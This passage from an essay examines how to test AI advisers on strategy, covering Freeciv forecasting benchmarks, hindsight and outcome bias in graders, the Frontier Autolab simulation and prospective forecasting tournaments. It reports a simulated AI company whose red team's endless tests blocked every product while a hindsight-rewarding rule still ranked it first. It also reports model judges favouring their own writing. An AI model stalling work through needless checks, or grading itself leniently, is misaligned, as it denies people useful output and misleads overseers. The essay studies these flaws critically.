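### ForecastBench-Sim

The results for language models are more detailed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) builds a test from Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. A model can't remember the outcome of a game that nobody has written about, which is an advantage over tests on real history.

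Each test begins with a game that the computer has played to turn 60. The model gets a report on the game so far, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies, money and armies, a list of events and a map for every tenth turn. It then answers questions about what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. In one game, the Komi civilisation has 19 cities and two of its four rivals have effectively collapsed, and one question is whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The model can't search the web or see any of the later turns.

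The researchers collected 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities from 11 games. They also tested whether the models could read the reports by asking about facts already in them. The models made almost no mistakes on these questions, so their forecasting errors probably didn't come from misreading the tables.

The forecasts were much worse. Among nine models that the researchers examined closely, all from 2025, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score on the yes-or-no questions, 0.220, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. The scores also depended on how far ahead the models had to look:

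| Turns ahead | Average Brier score of the nine models |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 |
| 150 | 0.287 |
| 210 | 0.264 |

At the two longer distances in the table, the average model would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. This fits Fearon's advice to keep what-ifs short, although a game turn doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real time.

The models forecast quantities as ranges of values with probabilities. Their average error was almost five times as large at 210 turns as at 30. They also underestimated how badly things could go. In a related analysis of the most distant forecasts, about half of the treasuries ended up below a level that only 10 percent should have fallen below. A strategic adviser with the same weakness would understate the risk of disaster.

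People may find the task just as difficult. In one trial, ten members of the public answered 24 questions about quantities by dividing their probability among five ranges. Their combined forecasts had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for dividing the probability equally every time. The trial was too small to show how well most people would do, and none of the participants was a selected forecaster like those in Tetlock's team.

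### Forecasts for a changed game

Most of these questions are ordinary forecasts. To test counterfactuals, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, changed one thing and let the computer play on. The change was either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 more gold. They told the model about the change before it made its forecast.

Statisticians distinguish P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happened, from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. For example, civilisations that become republics on their own in a game may already be richer than the others. If so, republics will tend to have more money even if the change of government does nothing. Changing a saved game to make a civilisation a republic removes this problem, which comparisons between real crises can't avoid.

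Lee and colleagues measured how much information about the change improved a model's forecasts. They compared both its forecast for the original game and its forecast for the changed game with what happened in the changed game. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 50 percent chance of passing a certain number of technologies, and raises this to 60 percent when told that the civilisation has become a republic. If the civilisation passes that number in the changed game, the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09.

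All nine models gained on average from both changes, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so they usually adjusted their forecasts in a useful direction. But some of these adjustments may have been easy. The Komi had 261 gold at turn 60, so a gift of 500 would obviously make them more likely to have a large treasury soon afterwards. It is harder to foresee whether they would spend it on an army and whom they would attack.

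The researchers also checked whether a model was reacting only to the word "if". When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 without the condition to 0.165 with it. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse than always saying 50 percent.

This result and the gains could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The changed games may have turned out so differently that the original forecasts would have been even less accurate for them. In that case, information about the republic improved the model's forecasts a little, but their errors were still very large. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the content of the condition mattered, and they describe these tests as demonstrations.

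They also ran each changed game forward only once for scoring, so a difference between two games may come partly from chance. They propose running the same starting position many times and comparing forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. Another proposal is to ask about the same event under several conditions and check whether the answers obey the rules of probability. This check would show whether language models make the kind of mistake Tetlock and Lebow found in experts.

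### From a game to a real crisis

Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who learn to reason well in simulated worlds will also reason better about the real one. He says the best validation would be for participants to do better when they return to real questions. A researcher could test this by training half of a group of analysts in the game and then asking everyone for forecasts about real decisions that governments are about to make. Scoring only the forecasts for the options that governments choose would be enough to compare the two halves. IARPA's summary does not report such a test.

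Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about language models. They compared 30 models' rankings on the game with their rankings on ForecastBench, which uses real events. The correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.63 for questions looking 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those looking 150 turns ahead, which is too low to distinguish from chance with so few models.

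Models that forecast well in the game therefore tend to forecast real events well too. This may only be because more capable models do better on most tests, since the game rankings had a similar correlation, 0.48, with a general index of capability. The result also isn't direct evidence about counterfactual judgment, because both rankings come from forecasts about a single course of events.

Part of the skill probably does not transfer. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its civilisations follow programmed strategies, so a forecaster who works out when the program attacks can use that knowledge in every game. Khrushchev, by contrast, could change his mind, learn from the last crisis or do something because he thought Kennedy would not expect it. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in their test may not carry over to worlds with such opponents. Knowledge of the real world can also be a handicap in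 a game, and Tetlock says participants in FOCUS had to be careful about applying it to *Civilization V*.

A model's poor forecasts in Freeciv show that it can interpret a situation perfectly, explain it well and still be badly wrong about what follows. They don't prove that its judgments about Cuba are equally poor, because its training data includes thousands of books about the Cold War but perhaps very little about how a Freeciv game develops after turn 60.

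A more realistic simulation might help. Lustick and Tetlock (2021) argue in *The simulation manifesto* for using simulation in geopolitical forecasting, and Lee and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which language models play people under social pressure. A simulated Khrushchev could then respond to a blockade or an air strike in ways no fixed rule specified. But his response would depend on assumptions about Soviet leaders that came from the designers or the model playing him. A forecaster who predicted it correctly would have shown that they understood the simulation, which might be wrong about the real Khrushchev. If the same language model played Khrushchev and gave the advice, it could do well by predicting its own behavior.

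Simulations are more useful for testing methods. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton, 2025) compares three ways of estimating how wrong a model's projections are for scenarios that never occurred, and uses a simulation to show where each works and fails. The checklist for what-ifs could be tested in a similar way. One group would use it to judge how changes to a game would affect the outcome, another would judge the same changes without it, and rerunning the game with those changes would show which group was more accurate. If the checklist didn't help even in a game, historians would have less reason to trust it on Munich or Cuba.

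The archive tournaments that Gill and colleagues propose would avoid the problem of artificial worlds, but newly opened files can only show what happened. A historian who correctly predicts what Khrushchev wrote in a secret letter has shown an understanding of Khrushchev. That understanding helps in judging how he would have responded to an air strike, but it doesn't prove the judgment correct.

For now, a tester can use expert or model judgments of the untried options only with a wide margin of error. In the earlier invented example, the leaders succeeded in 60 of 100 decisions, and the adviser had 49 known successes and 30 untried recommendations. If experts think half of the 30 would have worked, the adviser's total is 64, compared with the leaders' 60. But if the experts could be wrong by 20 percentage points either way, between 9 and 21 would have worked and the adviser's total is between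 58 and 70, so the adviser could still be worse than the leaders. No study has shown that experts' errors about real decisions are that small.

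## Graders who know how the story ended

Suppose two advisers wrote equally careful memos for Kennedy on 20 October 1962, one recommending a blockade and the other an air strike. Almost anyone grading the memos today knows that the Soviet missiles left Cuba after a blockade, and this knowledge can distort the grades in two ways.

Suppose the first memo gave a blockade a 55 percent chance of getting the missiles out, and that this was a fair estimate at the time. One grader thinks the chance was obviously about 80 percent and marks the memo down as too timid. This grader shows hindsight bias, because the outcome now seems more predictable than it was. A second grader accepts the 55 percent but shows outcome bias, giving the memo 8 out of 10 because the blockade worked when it would have received 5 if the blockade had failed. Showing graders a reliable estimate from the time may reduce hindsight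 bias, but it does nothing about outcome bias.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments, which he reported in the 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted by a medical journal in 2003). He gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage covered the start of the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and came with four possible endings. Some students read only that. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

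| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Students gave the ending they had read about a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

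The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11.

Higher estimates aren't always a mistake, as Fischhoff acknowledged, since a reader might learn something about mountain warfare from a Gurkha victory. His other two experiments avoid this problem. In the second, students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't read one. In the third, students who had read an ending had to guess the answers of others who didn't know it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This third task is close to a grader's, which is to judge what an adviser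 could have known.

Replications have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. In the larger, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), 431 Brazilians showed no significant difference, and the pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. The bias may therefore be weak when people read about an unfamiliar event that means nothing to them. But in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that later researchers have found it in many experiments and real-world settings.

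He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so a tester can't solve the problem by adding a warning to the grading instructions. Helping people to reconstruct their earlier point of view might work better. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for this. In its experiment, people judged the same events both with and without hindsight, and two weeks later judged them again as if they did not know the outcomes. In that later round, people whose last earlier judgment had been made with hindsight gave the true outcomes an average probability of 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who had last judged with hindsight set aside.

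### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician recommends a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

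The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to count, and seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Three of the later experiments bear directly on grading an adviser:

- In one, a man takes a certain 200 dollars instead of an 80 percent chance of 300. Students rated his choice 15.1, on a scale from −30 to 30, if they read that the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if they read that it would have paid 300. A grader who imagines a disastrous air strike may therefore think more highly of the memo for a blockade.
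- In another, students predicted how competent a physician would be in future. They gave physicians about 3.4 points more out of 100 after a success, although they knew that the physician had not performed the operation.
- In the last, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, with red winning. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching was wise after a black card and unwise after a red one, because a red card suggests a deck with many more. But after two wins 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing, while after two losses the figures were 3 and 12. They trusted the worse decision-maker more.

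Unlike hindsight bias, outcome bias has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death, and a similar gap in a later round. All this evidence comes from the same medical case, so the size of the effect on grades for strategic advice is unknown.

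Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence against a decision if the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A company's failure, for example, may suggest that its managers ignored a warning. Graders of AI advice have less reason to rely on the result, because they can read the entire brief.

### Frontier Autolab

In September 2026, Ghosh, an independent researcher, tried to score AI strategy directly against history. In Frontier Autolab, a language model plays all sixteen roles in a simulated company, from the chief executive to a "Red Team" that attacks every proposal. The company has to reinvent itself in nine eras, following the same steps each time. The eras begin in 1990, 1996, 2002, 2008, 2014, 2020, 2026, 2032 and 2040.

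1. A judge, also played by the model, writes a brief that may contain only facts from before the era began.
2. Three departments each write a memo with two proposals, and the Red Team criticises them.
3. The chief executive decides what the company will build and what it will abandon.
4. For the six eras that begin between 1990 and 2020, the judge describes what really happened and scores the decision. It checks the 2026 decision against the current market and the last two only for consistency and plausibility.
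5. The judge adds lessons to a "Playbook", which every later memo must cite or argue against.

The judge scores each historical decision out of 10 on five criteria: recognition of the coming change, timing, the choice of what to build, the courage to reinvent the company, and freedom from hindsight, where 10 means no later knowledge got in. It also gives a total out of 100.

Ghosh ran the sequence four times, which gave 24 historically scored decisions. In all 24, the judge rated the company's recognition of the coming change above its choice of what to build, by 1.9 points on average. In the first run, for example, a 1990 memo mentioned hypertext, the idea behind the web, but the board built an email gateway. In 1996 the company knew about ranking search results by clicks but built an exchange for business documents.

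Ghosh compares this with human firms, which often see a distant opportunity but invest close to what they already do. The scoring could also have produced part of the gap. The judge knew which idea to look for and had at least six chances to find it, in three memos with two proposals each, while the board made one choice.

In each run, the average total score was between 4.3 and 10 points higher for the last three historical eras than for the first three. But the company's marks for freedom from hindsight tended to fall as its totals rose. Within runs, the correlation between the two was −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The company may have learned from its Playbook and done better in eras that happened to be harder to judge without hindsight. Or the model may remember more about recent technology, which would make it easier to name the winners.

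In the first run, the company's plan for January 2020 called for changing course if a public language model appeared that was at least ten times larger than Nvidia's Megatron and worked from prompts alone. OpenAI released GPT-3, which fits that description, five months later. Ghosh had written this decision personally during a service outage, so any hindsight in it could have come from a human.

### The company that never shipped a product

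The company in the fourth run had the highest average score over the historical eras, but it never made anything. Its Red Team set a numerical test for every plan, such as stopping if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirmed a problem. The board adopted these tests each time, and the company spent fifty simulated years running manual pilots. Its Playbook contained only lessons about how to test ideas, and the company changed its business in three of eight transitions. The companies in the other runs, whose Playbooks held lessons about markets, changed their businesses in all eight.

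The scoring rule helps explain this result, because freedom from hindsight counted towards the total and a company that makes few claims about the future shows little hindsight. Ghosh's published figures allow the hindsight mark to be separated from the rest of the total. The totals below are twice the sum of the five marks, averaged over the six historical eras.

| Run | Total (of 100) | From freedom from hindsight (of 20) | From the other four marks (of 80) |
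|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.7 | 12.0 | 51.7 |
| Second | 64.3 | 10.3 | 54.0 |
| Third | 62.3 | 10.3 | 52.0 |
| Fourth, no product | 66.0 | 14.7 | 51.3 |

Without the marks for freedom from hindsight, the company with no product falls from first place to last. It came first only because the rule included those marks, though the differences in the final column are too small to rank the companies reliably.

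The experiment has other serious weaknesses, most of which Ghosh describes. Ghosh is the sole author, and the four runs were not a controlled comparison. The first run used Claude Opus 5.5 and the others used Luna 6, with the roles organised differently. The models in the later runs could probably see the first run's records, and the second run reused some of the first run's company names. In every run the same model played the company and the judge, and in the fourth the same session wrote the board's decisions and graded them. The judge also chose the facts for each brief, so knowledge of the outcome could have influenced the briefs as well. Frontier Autolab is therefore better evidence about the difficulties of grading than about how well AI models plan.

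### Language models as graders

A model that grades advice about Cuba has the same problem as the model that wrote it, because the training data for both includes how the crisis ended. Leaving the outcome out of the grading instructions doesn't help if the grader learned it in training. An adviser trained on accounts of the secret trade may stress the missiles in Turkey, and a grader trained on the same accounts may score this as foresight. The high score then rewards hindsight but appears to confirm that the advice was good.

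Telling the grader to forget the outcome may not be enough either, as Li and colleagues found with forecasting models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Jhang told models how 90 everyday situations had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside and estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than when they hadn't been told the outcome, so they didn't show the usual hindsight bias. But these outcomes were single sentences in a prompt, not famous events from the models' training data.

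Models can also judge a decision by how it happened to turn out. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 models write a lesson after an agent used the more reliable of two tools and it failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next job. It picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when it read an irrelevant note. Adding three sentences that told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5 percent. The effect was large in some models and small or absent in others, including all the Claude and GPT models. Frontier Autolab's Playbook consists of similar lessons, written after the judge has revealed the outcome.

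Nakayashiki also cites a study of legal responsibility by Almeida and colleagues in which hindsight affected language models much more than people. A tester therefore has to measure each grader's bias on the task being graded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault called "fallacy oversight", in which a model judge checks only the final answer and overlooks errors in the reasoning. Such a judge would give full marks to a memo that recommended the blockade for bad reasons.

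Model graders may also favour their own writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) called this "self-enhancement bias", but the researchers had too little data to establish it. A 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which Ghosh cites, reported that models recognise and favour their own text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) therefore advises against using the same model to write answers and grade them. In a test of strategy, the adviser and grader may also share assumptions, such as that caution is usually wise, and the grader will not flag them.

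### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to grade the advice before revealing the outcome. The grader reads the brief and the memo and records a grade that nobody can change later. The tester then reveals what happened and scores the forecasts by formula. The written record matters because people misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which students estimated how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, the students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

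Sealing the grades early works well for a decision that is still open, but a sealed grade means little if the grader already knows the outcome. An early grade also measures only how convincing the advice looked at the time. In September 1962, a panel of experts might well have marked down a memo that correctly predicted Soviet missiles in Cuba.

For older decisions, the tester can look for graders who do not know the case. A specialist in Latin American diplomacy could grade advice on an obscure fisheries dispute in the North Atlantic. The tester should ask afterwards whether the grader recognised the case and how they thought it had ended. But the people who know least about a case are often the least able to judge the advice. Someone who has never studied Soviet politics may not notice that a memo misunderstands Khrushchev.

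Checking whether a model grader has memorized an outcome requires a different test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes one for share prices, which gives a model a date but no news and asks it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers add the probabilities that the model assigns to "up" and "down". A total near 1 means that the model responds as if it had memorized the outcome. A tester could ask in the same way whether a dispute ended in a settlement, and drop any case with a high total. As with other tests of memory, a low total is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the outcome than a high total is that it has.

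Another approach is to show different graders the same advice with different endings and measure how far the grades move. Suppose a model advises a government to send a patrol boat to a disputed fishing ground. The tester divides the graders at random into three groups, with these invented results:

| Ending that the graders read | Average grade out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| The other side withdrew | 7.1 |
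| The boats exchanged fire and two sailors died | 5.4 |

The advice is identical, so the ending alone accounts for the difference of 1.7 points. If two advisers differ by one point on real cases, and the lower-rated one's cases ended badly more often, outcome bias could explain the whole difference. The group with no ending helps show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original could show this, because neither had such a group.

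The tester can't swap the ending of a crisis that the graders know, so swapping works best on obscure or invented cases. A model grader makes it easy to repeat the swap hundreds of times, but a model that ignores the endings of invented disputes might still be influenced by its memory of Cuba. The 1.7-point result is also an average for the panel, so subtracting it from one person's grade would not correct that grade.

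For a future version of Frontier Autolab, Ghosh proposes a judge from a different model family than the player. The judge would not know which version of the company it was grading, and two or three human graders would also score a sample of eras. This should reduce any preference a model has for its own writing, but it won't remove hindsight, because the human graders and models from different developers have read much of the same history.

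Ghosh also proposes an era with an invented history of technology. No model can remember what happened in it, so if the judge accuses the company of hindsight there, the judge must be wrong. This would measure the judge's false alarms, but not how many real leaks it misses.

Finally, the tester should fix the scoring rule before seeing any results and let a program add up the marks. The totals in Frontier Autolab followed different rules in different runs. In the first run, the judge's total was an overall impression, usually lower than the sum of its marks, so the published averages made that company look further behind than it was. A rule fixed in advance could still have rewarded a company for doing nothing. A tester can check for this by scoring a dummy adviser that always recommends waiting for more information. If the dummy beats every serious adviser on a set of practice cases, the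 rule needs changing before the real test begins.

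## Whether success on past decisions predicts good advice on new ones

Suppose a model has scored well on a hundred past decisions. The briefs contained nothing from after the decision dates, the graders did not know the outcomes, and the tester fixed the scoring rule in advance. A foreign ministry now wants to know whether to consult this model about a dispute that is still open. The score is a good reason to do so only if four premises hold:

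1. The score reflects skill, not memory of what happened.
2. The skill it reflects is skill at advising, not only at forecasting.
3. The ministry's future decisions resemble the past ones in the test.
4. The test had enough independent cases to rule out luck.

A model can meet three of these criteria and still be a poor choice. For example, it might give excellent advice on Cold War crises but useless advice on a dispute over fishing rights.

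### Scores that fall after the training data end

A model whose score comes from memory should score lower on events from after its training data end. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a drop in trading agents, which use a language model to decide what shares to buy and sell. The study ran five published agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, and let them trade Nasdaq-100 shares in two periods, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.8 and 13.4 percent, so a general boom or slump can't explain a difference in the agents' results.

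Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts returns for risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a risk-free investment) ÷ volatility of returns

All five agents did much worse on new data from the later period than in the backtest. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent and their total returns by 50 to 72 percent.

Memory may not explain the whole drop. The comparison covered only one period of each kind, and two markets that rise by the same amount can differ in other ways. The agents' designers may also have tuned them on data from years like 2021. The returns that remained also aren't necessarily evidence of skill, since almost anyone who held shares in late 2024 made money. Jia lists several other studies that found a similar decline in financial tasks.

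The researchers also changed the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing real prices with random ones. Depending on the agent, 69 to 82 percent of predictions stayed the same. Some of the changes may not have mattered, but agents that relied on their inputs would probably have changed their predictions more often. Someone testing strategic advice could reverse an important fact in the brief and see whether the recommendation changes.

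Training a model on past cases can improve its performance on those cases but worsen it on new ones. When Li, Zeng and colleagues trained two small models on share data from 2020 to 2022, the models' accuracy on that period rose from 52 to 72 percent and from 55 to 77 percent, but their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. A developer who keeps adjusting an AI adviser until it does well on a set of historical crises could get the same result.

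### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

Language models also do well on questions whose answers they could not have memorized. The main evidence is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

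AI models may have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests didn't detect a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove there is none.

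The superforecasters who serve as the human baseline last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions AI systems have answered since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

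Some of the AI systems' success may also come from copying people. About half of the ranking rests on questions from prediction markets, where a system can start from the current market price. A ministry considering a blockade usually has no such price to give it. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could match the human crowd just by looking up its forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

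Metaculus reduces this problem by hiding the forecasts of its professional human forecasters, or Pros, from the AI systems. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pros on events that haven't happened yet. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots gave it 50 percent and the Pros 61 percent, the score is about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

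| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the last two tournaments was too small to distinguish from zero. Language models can therefore forecast very well without knowing the outcome. But a skilled model can still get an inflated score on past decisions, because it may remember some of the outcomes and only have to forecast the rest.

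### From forecasting to advising

Most forecasting questions are about what will happen, while an adviser has to say what would happen under each option. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new test.

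Conditional forecasts of real events may also reflect correlations that aren't causal, a problem that changed games in Freeciv avoid. In Alexander's example, a weak economy in 2027 could follow a Democratic win in 2026 only because an already weak economy had helped the party win. One remedy is to ask the model about every combination of the relevant conditions and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

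The usual scores can also reward the wrong skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 50 percent chance of happening and 50 about events that have a 5 percent chance. Two forecasters take it, and each is good at only one kind:

| Forecaster | Brier score on 50 percent events | Brier score on 5 percent events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
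| Somewhat better than chance on even odds | 0.15 | 0.0475 | about 0.10 |

The second forecaster wins, but a president would probably prefer an adviser who knows which crises will lead to war, even if that adviser is no use on questions with even odds.

### Thirty live ventures

The prospective test closest to strategy comes from business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested 19 language models on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model received a summary of about 500 words for each project, without its name or the amount raised so far. It compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and each time picked the one it expected to raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of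 wins.

A group of 346 managers did the same task, each making some of the comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers collected all the predictions within 72 hours and put them in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

They then measured the rank correlation between each prediction and the money raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
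|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

Gemini put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor. Combined human and AI rankings were no more accurate than the best model's rankings alone.

This is good evidence that some models can judge unfamiliar ventures without knowing the outcome, but the 870 comparisons are based on only 30 outcomes, so the test is smaller than it looks. The researchers calculate that a correlation has to be above about 0.31 to count as better than chance. Gemini was clearly better than the combined managers (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor could more easily be luck (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top scorer among that many has probably had some luck.

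The models ranked ventures by funds raised, and nobody asked them to advise on a choice. All 30 projects went ahead, so the researchers could check every prediction, whereas a government that orders a blockade never sees what an air strike would have done. The projects also didn't react to the models' predictions, but Khrushchev would have reacted to Kennedy's move. Csaszar himself says in Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, that the "chess moment" for strategy has not arrived.

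An adviser also has to turn a good forecast into a good plan. The simulated companies in Frontier Autolab were better at recognising a coming change than at deciding what to build, and the Kickstarter test would have measured only the first ability.

### Whether skill lasts and transfers

People who have forecast well tend to keep doing so. Metaculus selects its Pros mainly for their records in earlier tournaments. When it ranked Pros and bots individually in spring 2026, the Pros took nine of the top ten places. By Wilson's count, they took the top four places and six of the top ten that summer, after the bots had improved. These results are indirect evidence that forecasting success persists, because they compare the Pros with bots rather than with people who had weaker records.

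Some AI systems also do well repeatedly. Cassi and manticAI both finished among the six best bots in the spring tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August both were also in the top five of a separate Metaculus contest open to people. But developers keep changing these systems, so their repeated success may be due more to the developers than to a particular model.

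Success on one subject is weaker evidence of good advice on another. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. The samples were small, but the results suggest that testers should report scores separately for each kind of decision, since an adviser could be good on arms control but only average on secession.

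Forecasts about AI are an extreme case. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Alexander adds that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. It solved one that autumn. The superforecasters had earned their records in geopolitics, where things changed more slowly.

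A good record doesn't always give superforecasters an advantage over subject experts on less unusual subjects either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from 2022 on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and found that the two groups did about equally well.

Test questions can also differ from real decisions even when they cover the same subject. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench concerned security and defence. Nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. A model could do well on them by extrapolating trends, without understanding what any government wanted.

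If most cases in a set of historical decisions are confrontations between Washington and Moscow, an adviser can do well just by learning how Soviet leaders behaved. Choosing cases by a fixed rule makes the set more like the decisions governments faced at the time, but it can't supply past examples of a new kind of decision, such as how to respond when another state's AI system disrupts a power grid.

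### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester can mark each piece of advice right or wrong, and wants to tell an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time from one who flips a coin. By the usual standards, the test should mistake a coin-flipper for someone with a different success rate no more than 5 percent of the time. It should also detect the better adviser at least 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of cases it needs is:

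n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

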